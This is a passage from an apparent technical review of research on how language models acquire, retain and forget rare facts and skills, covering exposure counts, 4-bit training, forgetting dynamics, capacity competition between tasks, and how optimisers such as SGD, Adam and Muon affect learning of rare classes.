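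*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a slower rise in models with 360 million parameters. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts climbed quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. This result isn't directly comparable with Lu and Zhang's, because the two experiments used different training data and different tests. Lu and Zhang gave their models the beginning of a familiar sentence to complete, which may be easier than choosing between answers.

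The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on how much else the model has to store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2 models of many sizes on biographies of up to ten million invented people. They measured stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. After 100 exposures to each fact, the models could store about one bit per parameter, or about 100 million bits for a model with 100 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures, they could store about two bits per parameter.

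Ten times as many exposures only doubled what the models could store. With 1,000 exposures, a model learned nearly everything as long as the data required no more than about 1.8 bits per parameter. But each model saw every fact equally often, so these capacities don't show which facts a model would keep if it lacked room for both common and rare ones.

### The same exposures, less knowledge

Even with identical data, one model can learn less from each exposure than another. Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers, but 4-bit numbers make training cheaper. Lu and Zhang designed their experiment to compare number formats. They simulated training with NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA that rounds numbers much more coarsely than 16-bit formats do.

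The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall when they trained only on biographies, and 1.52 times as many when they trained on the mixture with web text. Yet their average loss on held-out text was only 0.5% and about 2% higher, respectively. Rounding during the test caused some of the gap in exposures. When Lu and Zhang tested the same models with 16-bit numbers, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

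Average loss barely shows the effect of 4-bit training on rare facts because it gives those facts so little weight. The invented people formed nine groups of equal size, which appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. Out of every 511 biographies, 256 were about the most common group and only one was about the rarest. In the biography-only runs, 4-bit training raised the loss on facts seen one to four times by 0.67 to 0.85, but by at most 0.07 on facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 if every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 when facts were weighted by how often they appear. Including the template words that every biography repeats made the average increase even smaller. In the runs with web text, the held-out text contained none of the biographies, so the loss on it didn't measure these facts.

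Rounding makes the gradients noisier, and Lu and Zhang reproduced part of the harm from rounding by adding random noise to the gradients of a 16-bit model. How much one exposure reinforces a fact therefore varies with how noisy the update is.

Lu and Zhang also tried switching from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers for the last fifth of training. Among facts with at most eight exposures, the switch did not reduce the deficit for those that appeared only before it. Those that appeared only afterwards still had about half the usual deficit, even though the model learned them with 16-bit numbers. Lu and Zhang suggest that 4-bit training may have delayed the formation of shared circuits that support recall. If so, how quickly a model learns a rare fact depends partly on circuits that other facts have reinforced.

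### Frequent facts lost, rare facts learned

Language models can forget even facts that appear often in ordinary text. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and things appeared in each training step, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted a fact as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question about it.

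The model learned more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, but it also forgot more of the frequent ones. It learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together one to ten times, and it forgot 5.2% of the facts where they appeared together more than 1,000 times.

A model can only forget facts it has learned, and this one had learned more of the frequent facts, which makes the first figure less surprising. The percentages appear to be shares of all facts in a group, not just those the model had already learned, so they don't show that the model is more likely to forget a frequent fact it has learned than a rare one. But they do show that a model can forget a fact mentioned more than 1,000 times.

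The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. This seems to conflict with the experiments on verbatim memorisation, in which late exposures at a very low learning rate taught models little. One possible explanation is that a low learning rate also reduces interference, so that facts the model had partly learned earlier become reliable, but Gottesman and colleagues didn't test this. The best period for learning differed by type of fact, and came earlier for people's religions than for countries.

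Among common facts, those with more than 1,000 joint mentions of subject and answer, the ones the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both explicitly. The rarest facts showed no such difference, because all their passages named both. The pattern among common facts is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with explicit ones to test whether wording is the cause.

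### Answers that come back

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. The two groups had no answers in common, so people in A came from one set of cities and people in B from another. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's set, without showing it any of the old facts again.

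Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then declined slowly. Researchers call this kind of reversible loss spurious forgetting. When the new answers came from both sets, recall of both groups instead declined slowly from the start.

To explain it, Palit and colleagues built a simplified memory in which a vector represents the subject of each fact:

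$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector μ is the same for all facts, for example because they all use the sentence "The hometown of ... is ...". The vector e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. Training on the new facts then changes the internal state h of every old fact by roughly

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. At first, all the new facts need a similar correction, towards B's set of answers. Their gradients therefore add up, and the states of all the old facts shift together. The answers for A now lose to those for B, but the differences between individual facts about A hardly change. Even at the lowest point, the simplified memory still ranked the correct answer first among A's answers for most of these facts.

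The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to predict, so training reverses it and the model can recall the old facts again. In simplified memories without normalisation, recall of A never recovered. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating, causing the slow decline.

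Palit and colleagues tested this explanation in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the answer scores for the facts about A. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

They then trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts whose answers didn't overlap with those of the old facts they tracked. Recall of the old facts again collapsed, recovered and slowly declined when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it didn't recover when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old answers, so most of the old knowledge was still there. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

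The researchers think recall didn't recover by itself in the second case because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful. They acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways, and that they studied only one pretrained model.

Accuracy on the old facts can therefore return without any updates that reinforce them, and the damage Pope describes better matches the slow decline. Chang and colleagues probably also measured mostly slow decline, since the collapse requires new answers concentrated in one region, and ordinary pretraining text is much more varied.

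### How much does frequency explain?

The number of exposures is a good predictor of which facts a model has learned when some appeared ten times and others several thousand times. It is a much poorer predictor among facts with similar counts, where what the model had already learned partly explains why it learned some and not others.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, held the number of new exposures constant. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the reference codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model saw each term with its code in five wordings per epoch. Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

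The model needed an average of 2.9 epochs (about 15 exposures) to learn a pair with latent knowledge, and 11.4 epochs (about 57 exposures) without it. How often a code appeared in the medical literature predicted how quickly the model learned it, and so did the number of diseases that a medical database linked to the term. How often the term appeared didn't predict this, probably because an article that mentions ataxia without its code doesn't expose the model to the pair.

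A smaller part of the experiment tested retention. The model already knew 43 codes from a second vocabulary, and training included about half of them. The model was more likely to forget the codes that training left out. Weight decay was switched off, so it can't have caused the forgetting. The sample is small, but the result matches what Pope's survival claim predicts.

Earlier frequency may matter mostly because it determines where the model starts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued pretraining three models on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. Half had been frequent in an earlier training corpus, and half had been rarer but had still appeared in at least 1,000 documents each. The new training data included each one's main page and up to 99 other pages that mentioned it. The researchers counted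 a person or place as learned if the model averaged at least 60% on ten questions.

The frequent ones repeatedly crossed this line in both directions over ten epochs, while the rarer ones seldom reached it. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that earlier frequency is the strongest predictor of learning. But the average scores suggest that the rarer group improved just as much and seldom reached the line because it started further below it. At the best checkpoint of the OLMo model, the average score had risen from 49% to 56% for the frequent group and from 33% to 42% for the rarer one. The other two models also improved by about the same amount on both groups.

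More exposures didn't always improve recall. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model on only the 100 main pages for 100 epochs, recall peaked at 37% to 38% after three to five epochs, then fell to between 20% and 23%, even though the model's predictions of the pages improved or held steady. The experiment doesn't show whether the facts it no longer recalled were erased or only inaccessible.

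In the same model, the circuit for naming heads of state changed sharply during the first epoch and kept changing afterwards. Mousavi and colleagues think these constant changes explain why facts didn't last. However, experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest caution, because different circuit diagrams can describe the same mechanism. The training method may also have contributed, because it updated only a small set of added weights in the attention layers. These models may therefore have been less able to store facts than they would be in ordinary pretraining.

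The age of a fact also seems to matter. *KoAGE* (2026) tested how well recent models know new Korean words. Among words mentioned equally often in a collection of texts, accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points for each extra year a word had existed before the model's training data ended. Older words may have appeared in more varied contexts, or in more text outside the collection, so this isn't necessarily an effect of timing within training.

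None of these experiments varied frequency, timing, wording and existing knowledge independently, so the contribution of each is unknown. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's result suggests that existing knowledge can change the number of exposures a fact needs by a factor of four. That is small compared with the range of frequencies in ordinary text, where one fact can appear thousands of times as often as another.

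## Why do larger models keep rare skills that smaller ones lose?

When two models train on the same text and see a rare skill equally often, it can happen that only the larger one learns it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to competition between tasks. In a small network, common and simple tasks take up the available capacity, and updates for them erase what the network learned from one rare example before the next one arrives. A larger network has spare capacity, so it retains more of that learning until the next example.

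### Which features a narrow network keeps

Huang and colleagues first analysed a linear network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has its own features, which are directions in the input that determine the right answer. All the tasks share one hidden layer of N units, and N is the network's width. Each feature has a utility:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\, \lambda_{k,j}$$

Here π is how often task k appears in training, and λ is the weight of feature j within that task. Representing a feature lowers the network's average loss by that feature's utility. N units can represent at most N complete features, so the loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility. Using a unit to represent a mixture of features doesn't lower the loss further. For example, an equal mixture of a feature with utility 0.15 and one with utility 0.10 lowers the loss by 0.125, while the better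 feature alone lowers it by 0.15.

Suppose tasks A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the training data, and each has three features, with weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.11. Their utilities are then:

| Feature | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Third | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.011 |

A network with three units could represent the main feature of every task, which would leave a loss of 0.36. But the loss is only 0.31 if the third unit represents A's second feature instead of C's main feature. The best solution therefore represents none of C's features. A fourth unit would represent C's main feature.

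Whether the network keeps C also depends on the other tasks. If A's second feature had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.25, its utility would be 0.06, and C's main feature would get the third unit, even with C's frequency and the network's width unchanged.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 such tasks, and the losses closely matched these predictions. They also trained networks of six of these widths for a million steps, ten times longer than usual, but tasks that hadn't fitted into a network still didn't improve, so the narrow networks weren't just slower to learn. When the tasks also differed in how many features they needed (their complexity), frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

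### Why common tasks stop overwriting rare ones

The utility rule describes the best solution for a given width, but not how a network learns a task that it seldom sees. For that, Huang and colleagues derived a limit on the combined gradient of the common tasks:

$$\lVert G_{\text{common}} \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\, \delta}$$

μ₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, and δ is the total utility of those features that the network doesn't yet represent. As the network learns the common tasks, δ shrinks and their gradient has to weaken. If A and B are the common tasks, a network with six units can represent all their features and bring δ to zero. With three units, δ can't fall below 0.174.

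A large δ only permits a large gradient, however. A narrow network that has settled on its best solution for the common tasks has no net gradient from them either. The difference appears when a rare example disturbs that solution. Suppose an update for C tilts the unit that represents A's second feature by an angle θ towards C's main feature. The total loss then changes by

$$(0.15 - 0.10)\,\sin^2\theta$$

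This is positive, so further training turns the unit back. In a network with four units, the weakest common feature is B's second one, with a utility of only 0.075. Tilting the unit from that feature towards C's main feature lowers the loss, so training increases the tilt. A rare feature can therefore survive before the common tasks are perfectly learned, as long as its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature that would otherwise occupy the unit.

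Huang and colleagues also worked out how quickly the turning back happens when a single unit has to serve two tasks. After an update for the rare task, G updates for the common task leave about this fraction of the tilt:

$$e^{-2\eta G}$$

With a learning rate η of 0.01, 82% is left after 10 updates and 14% after 100. If the next rare example comes only after 100 updates, the unit has to start almost from the beginning. In their simulation with two units, each unit specialised in a different task, and the network kept both skills.

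### The same exposures, further apart

Huang and colleagues tested whether the gap between rare examples matters while keeping the rare task's overall frequency fixed. They withheld the task's examples for a chosen number of steps, then put all the missed examples into a single batch. With batches of 512 and a rare-task frequency of roughly 0.06%, a gap of 64 steps puts about 20 rare examples into one batch, and a gap of 1,280 steps puts in about 390.

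Networks of every width retained less of the rare task when its batches were further apart, but retention fell far more steeply in narrow networks. A narrow network briefly represented the task after each rare batch, then lost nearly all of it before the next one. Wide networks retained enough for the next batch to build on. The common tasks were largely unaffected.

This is close to a causal test of Pope's hypothesis, because the number of exposures stays the same while the number of reinforcing updates changes. But the total size of those updates probably changes too. Training used AdamW and capped the length of the gradient, so a batch with 390 rare examples is unlikely to move the weights about 20 times as far as one with 20. Some of the harm from long gaps may therefore come from weaker learning. The measured decline between rare batches is better evidence of forgetting, and its dependence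 on width is hard to explain without competition for room in the network.

The retention law gives each pattern a fixed rate of loss, whereas here the rate depends on how much room the other tasks leave.

### Language models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed two artificial tasks into the training data that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. Each task used 100 random words that secretly stood for the numbers 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these words and had to predict a third word indicating whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, it had to predict the word for their sum modulo 100.

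Half of the 10,000 possible pairs were used for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the order of the words or the rule for adding them. Across the runs, a task's frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At one example per batch, each training pair appeared about ten times over 50,000 batches.

Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks. Only the larger models grokked addition, and only at the higher frequencies. In models that had learned the tasks, Huang and colleagues found the features they expected: a single direction that ordered the 100 words for the comparison task, and circular patterns like those Nanda and colleagues found for the addition task. At the same task frequency, larger models acquired these features faster.

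A small model could do worse on a rare task only because it is worse at predicting text in general. To check this, Huang and colleagues compared models at the same loss on ordinary text. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of every size then had about the same task loss. With one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their task losses levelled off at different values. Size therefore affected task loss, beyond its effect on general text prediction, only when the task was rare.

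They also repeated the matched-frequency experiment, giving the models N comparison examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. The loss on the task was almost the same for short gaps but higher for long ones.

### How strong is the gradient evidence?

Huang and colleagues measured interference directly by comparing the direction of the gradient for the whole comparison task with that of the gradient from ordinary text. They did this only for selected neurons in the first feed-forward layer, where the models did most of the computation for the task. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

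The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and 0.00008 in the one-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. Updates for ordinary text thus had almost no consistent effect on the comparison task in the larger model, but they repeatedly moved the smaller model's weights along the task's direction. Huang and colleagues attribute this movement to chance overlap.

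When a batch included comparison examples, the gradient of the whole batch had a similarity of 0.08 with the task's direction in the largest of the three models and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the smallest model, the similarity varied so much between batches that the examples' contribution was hard to detect.

These figures are weaker evidence of damage than they appear. A positive similarity means an update helps the task, so the average of 0.10 would by itself suggest that ordinary text supports the comparison task in the small model. Any damage would have to come from the large swings around that average. Random directions also tend to be closer to right angles in higher dimensions. Each neuron in the larger model has about 11 times as many incoming weights, which alone could shrink chance overlaps by a factor of about 3. Smaller overlaps of this kind would still fit the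 idea that larger models have more room, but they wouldn't show that training separated the tasks.

Huang and colleagues consider their explanation a partial account of scaling, because what a network can represent and how efficiently it learns from data also matter. They did not test larger models or models trained for much longer than usual. They chose task frequencies similar to those of natural tasks, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. In the language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They suggest that making a task more common may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

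### Skills learned in order of use

An earlier theory also predicts that larger models reach further into the long tail. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

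$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C skills. The loss from the skills it doesn't learn is then proportional to N to the power −α. If C is 1,000 and α is 0.4, a network with one million parameters learns the 1,000 most used skills, and one with ten million learns the 10,000 most used. The larger network's loss from unlearned skills is about 40% of the smaller one's. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly with size even if each skill appears suddenly.

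Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial tasks. In each one, the network had to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Wider networks learned more of the tasks, roughly from most to least frequent. This order was less regular when the researchers varied width than when they varied the amount of data.

The evidence from language models was much less precise. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of a small Pythia model's correct predictions by the similarity of their gradients. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it. They also said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

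In the quantization model, networks learn skills in order of frequency because every skill takes up the same amount of capacity. Huang and colleagues drop that assumption, so their networks can learn part of a task, and can learn a simple rare task before a complex common one. They also offer a reason why less useful skills don't last, whereas the quantization model doesn't include forgetting.

Later tests suggest that frequency affects the order in which networks learn skills but doesn't determine it alone. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) divide how often a skill is needed by how hard it is to learn given the skills already present. In 64 artificial tasks of equal complexity, networks learned the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. When some tasks built on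 others, the networks learned the simpler parent tasks first if both kinds appeared about equally often. When the dependent tasks appeared five times as often as their parents, the networks learned most of the dependent tasks first. They have not tested the theory on natural language.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple and combined tasks in language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. In 54 of 76 cases, combined tasks appeared no earlier than their components. Liu and colleagues criticise the quantization model for treating skills as independent. They didn't measure how often each skill occurs in the training data, so the shared order could reflect difficulty as much as frequency.

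The quantization model also assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency when each example appears only once. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), that relationship makes sense only for plain SGD.

### Three thousand exposures and almost nothing learned

If survival depends on competition, even very many exposures might not be enough for a small model. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model memorised almost none of 320,000 biographies, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. Other experiments on factual recall used far fewer exposures, between ten and a thousand.

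Accuracy rose suddenly as the model's size or the share of biographies increased. In shorter runs, the same model memorised almost nothing until the share passed about 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy at a share of 30% and about 80% accuracy at 40%. When the researchers fixed the share and varied the model's size, accuracy also stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly. Replacing the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line produced similar jumps, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

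Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack of limited size. Each bit of capacity goes wherever it reduces the total loss most. As long as another bit reduces the loss more when used for web text than for biographies, none goes to the biographies. A larger model has already learned the patterns in web text that reduce the loss most, so learning the next ones helps less, and learning biographies can reduce the loss by as much or more.

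This explanation suggests that a model can memorise more biographies if its training data contains fewer of them, each repeated more often. Gu and colleagues removed some biographies at random and repeated the rest more often, keeping biographies' total share of the training data the same. The model then memorised more biographies, because memorising each remaining one reduced the training loss more per bit of capacity. Their theory assumes that training finds the best use of limited capacity, so it predicts this outcome but doesn't explain how updates for web text prevent the model from memorising biographies.

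### Size, spare capacity and other explanations

Capacity helps only if other knowledge hasn't already filled it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained two models with six million parameters each, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on text the models had generated. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second was so full that it could learn Spanish only by losing some English.

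Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less in later training. But replay, which means continuing to train on the old data, reduced forgetting much more than size did. Replaying text generated by the model worked about as well as replaying its original training data. Spare capacity therefore reduces the need for reinforcement, but when a model has enough capacity, reinforcement protects old knowledge more effectively than extra size does.

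Larger models may also learn rare tasks for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that each attention head has a separate chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. Huang and colleagues used 8 heads in their smallest models and 32 in their largest, so their comparison of sizes can't rule out this explanation. Their experiments with different gaps are better evidence for retention because they vary the timing without changing the model.

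Width isn't always enough either. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), transformers that had to learn four hidden rules together stayed near chance on test data even at four times the width. Introducing the rules one after another worked. The wide models fitted their training data well, so they apparently had enough capacity, but training found a solution that didn't generalize.

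Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that model size made little difference for a skill that other data support. They trained chess models on games but removed 90% of the training signal for moves made in response to check, though the models still saw those moves in the input. At the same loss on all other positions, the missing signal delayed learning to respond to check by about the same amount in models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters.

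This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues. Positions in check make up about 7% of the data, so even a tenth of them provides a lot of practice. Huang and colleagues found little effect of size at their higher frequencies too. A model can also learn much of what it needs to escape check from the rest of the game. Models that had never received the training signal for these positions later acquired the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or at most 7.5% including the steps used to restart the optimiser. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as learning the real one. The words in the OLMo experiments stood for random numbers, so other text could help much less.

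### What changes in the hypothesis

Pope compares circuits by how many training examples reinforce them. Under the utility rule, a circuit's survival also depends on how much it reduces the loss on each of those examples, how useful the competing circuits are, and how many circuits the network has room for. So a circuit that is reinforced equally often in two networks can survive in one and disappear in the other.

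General circuits can still have the advantage that Pope expects. Each feature in Huang and colleagues' analysis belongs to one task, but if two tasks share a feature, its utilities for those tasks add up. Suppose the main feature of task C were identical to the second feature of task B. The shared feature would have a utility of 0.175, more than A's second feature, so the network with three units would keep it. A rare skill can therefore survive in a small model if it relies on circuits that common tasks also use.

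The displacement claim should hold less often as networks grow. If a network has room for both a general circuit and a memorising one, reinforcing the first doesn't require removing the second, although weight decay may still remove it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, memorised labels displaced in-context learning more slowly in wider networks. Park and colleagues found the opposite, that width favoured memorisation, which shows that extra room can also help a competing circuit.

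## Does the choice of optimiser change how much frequency matters?

Pope's hypothesis is about the number of updates that reinforce a circuit, but the size of each update depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Under plain gradient descent, rare words and facts get smaller updates in total than common ones. Adam (which AdamW is based on) and the newer Muon make up for much of this difference, so a model can learn many more rare facts from the same data.

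### From gradients to updates

Suppose a model has to learn two classes, one with 99% of the training examples and the other with 1%. Each class has one weight of its own, whose error starts at 1 and should fall to 0. If every step uses the whole dataset, both weights get an update at every step, but each class's gradient is multiplied by its share of the data, π. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the remaining error is

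$$(1 - \eta\pi)^t$$

With a learning rate of 1, the common class's error falls to 0.01 in one step, while the rare class takes about 458 steps to reach the same error. Raising the learning rate helps little, because above about 2 the common class's weight overshoots by more each time. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar simplified problem to explain its results.

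Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. With steps of 0.01, both errors reach zero after 100 steps. The weights then keep jumping back and forth around their correct values unless the steps shrink.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

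If a weight's gradient stays at 0.01, Adam's m and the square root of its v are both 0.01, so their ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a weight whose gradient stays at 0.99, so Adam changes both weights by the same amount at each step.

Small minibatches weaken this effect. If each minibatch is a single example, the rare class's weight might get a gradient of 1 in one step out of 100 and 0 in the others. Averaged over enough steps, m and v are both 0.01, so the ratio m/√v is 0.1. The rare class's weight moves about a tenth as far as the common one's, compared with about a hundredth under gradient descent.

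Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. It breaks the running average of the gradient into perpendicular directions, each with a strength s, and then sets every strength to 1:

$$\sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Sign descent makes the updates to individual weights equal in size. Muon instead equalises the update's size across directions, each of which can involve every weight in the matrix.

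### Rare words, barcodes and random labels

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Rare words together make up a large part of any text. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this law exactly, the words outside the 1,000 most common would make up about a third of the text.

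Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and divided its tokens into ten groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training, even though the training data included those tokens.

Rare words might just be harder to predict, so the researchers also created rare classes from images. They took the MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added 10,240 new classes with five images each, so that about half of the images belonged to rare classes. The new images were copies of digits with a small barcode in the corner, and each combination of digit and barcode was a separate class. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both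 halves. When the researchers trained on the barcoded images alone, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps. Gradient descent could therefore learn the barcoded classes, and it failed only when they were mixed with much more common ones.

The experiment used the entire dataset at every step, so each class contributed to every update. Gradient descent was slow on the rare classes because their contribution to each update was small, not because it updated on them less often.

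A similar gap appeared in larger image classifiers. ResNet-18 learned about equally well with SGD and Adam on a subset of ImageNet with equal class sizes, but it learned worse with SGD than with Adam when the class sizes followed Zipf's law.

The effect appeared even in a linear model trained on random inputs with random labels, which could only memorise the label for each input. But when the inputs were nearly at right angles to each other, gradient descent learned rare and common classes equally fast. Belonging to a common class helps gradient descent learn an example only if the example's gradient lines up with those of other examples in the class. Chatterjee's account of shared gradients requires the same condition.

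Two further comparisons suggest that the size of the updates matters. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped rare classes less than sign descent did, because it leaves the relative sizes of the updates for common and rare classes unchanged. Multiplying each class's loss by one over the square root of its frequency, which gives rare classes more weight, consistently improved SGD without additional examples.

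### What the linear proof establishes

Kunstner and colleagues also proved that gradient descent is slow on rare classes in a linear classifier. All inputs from a class are identical, and each class has an input direction of its own, so classes can't interfere with each other. The weights start at zero and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. With c classes, the loss on class k after time t is

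$$\text{gradient descent:}\quad \ell_k(t) \approx \frac{1}{\pi_k t}$$

$$\text{sign descent:}\quad \ell_k(t) = \log\!\left(1 + (c-1)\,e^{-ct}\right)$$

The first formula holds once t is large enough. Under gradient descent, the score of the right answer rises at a speed proportional to π(1 − p), where π is the class's frequency and p is the right answer's current probability. Rare classes are therefore learned more slowly from the start, and learning slows further as the predictions improve. Under sign descent, the score rises at a constant speed that doesn't depend on π or p.

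A model trained on two classes, one with 99% of the examples and the other with 1%, starts by giving the correct class a probability of 50% on examples of either. When gradient descent has raised this probability to 99% for the common class, it is only 61% for the rare class, which takes 99 times as long as the common class to reach 99%. Under sign descent, both classes reach 99% at the same time.

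The proof is about speed, since gradient descent does eventually learn the rare class. In the experiment with random labels, longer training also lowered the loss on every class. The setting also favours sign descent, because each input direction corresponds to one column of weights. In a real network, a fact is usually spread over many weights that other facts also use.

### Muon and the storage of facts

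For facts that share weights, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, start from a simple model of memory. A vector e represents a question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, and a vector o represents the answer. The weight matrix stores each fact as the product of its two vectors:

$$W = \sum_i o_i\, e_i^\top$$

If the question vectors are at right angles and have length 1, multiplying W by one of them returns only that question's answer. The vectors measured in Llama 3 8B were nearly at right angles. At the start of training, the gradient is close to a sum of the same products, each multiplied by how often the fact appears. The frequencies therefore become the strengths in Muon's decomposition, and Muon sets them all to 1.

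Wang and colleagues proved that in this model Muon learns all facts almost equally well, whatever their frequencies. Gradient descent learns common facts better than rare ones. Suppose there are about 1,000 facts, and a fifth of them make up 80% of the data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. By their formula for a single large step, when gradient descent gives the right answer a probability of 99% for a common fact, it gives the right answer only about 0.2% for a rare one, twice what guessing would give.

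For Adam, which the proof represents by sign descent, the result depends on how the facts' vectors line up with the individual weights. Sign descent learns all facts equally well with some vectors but not with others. The imbalance in the proof's example would be the same whatever the facts' frequencies were, so the proof explains how Adam could learn some facts worse than others, but not why those should be the rare ones.

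They tested the optimisers by training a 160-million-parameter transformer to answer questions about invented people. One person had 196,608 question-and-answer samples in the dataset, while 16,384 people had six each. The table shows how often the model got the first token of the answer right for three of the rarer groups of people. SGD used momentum, which averages recent gradients.

| Samples per person | SGD, 10,000 steps | Adam, 5,000 steps | Adam, 10,000 steps | Muon, 5,000 steps | Muon, 10,000 steps |
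|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 42% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 29% | 30% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 13% | 11% | 26% | 32% | 98% |

At 10,000 steps, the model trained with Muon had learned almost all the facts about the rarest people, and the one trained with Adam had learned few. But Adam's results at 10,000 steps look much like Muon's at 5,000. Much of Muon's advantage could therefore come from learning all facts roughly twice as fast, rather than from learning common and rare facts at more equal rates. Frequency also mattered under Muon. After 2,000 steps, the Muon model's accuracy was 85%, 39% and 14% on the three groups, far from the equal progress the theory predicts.

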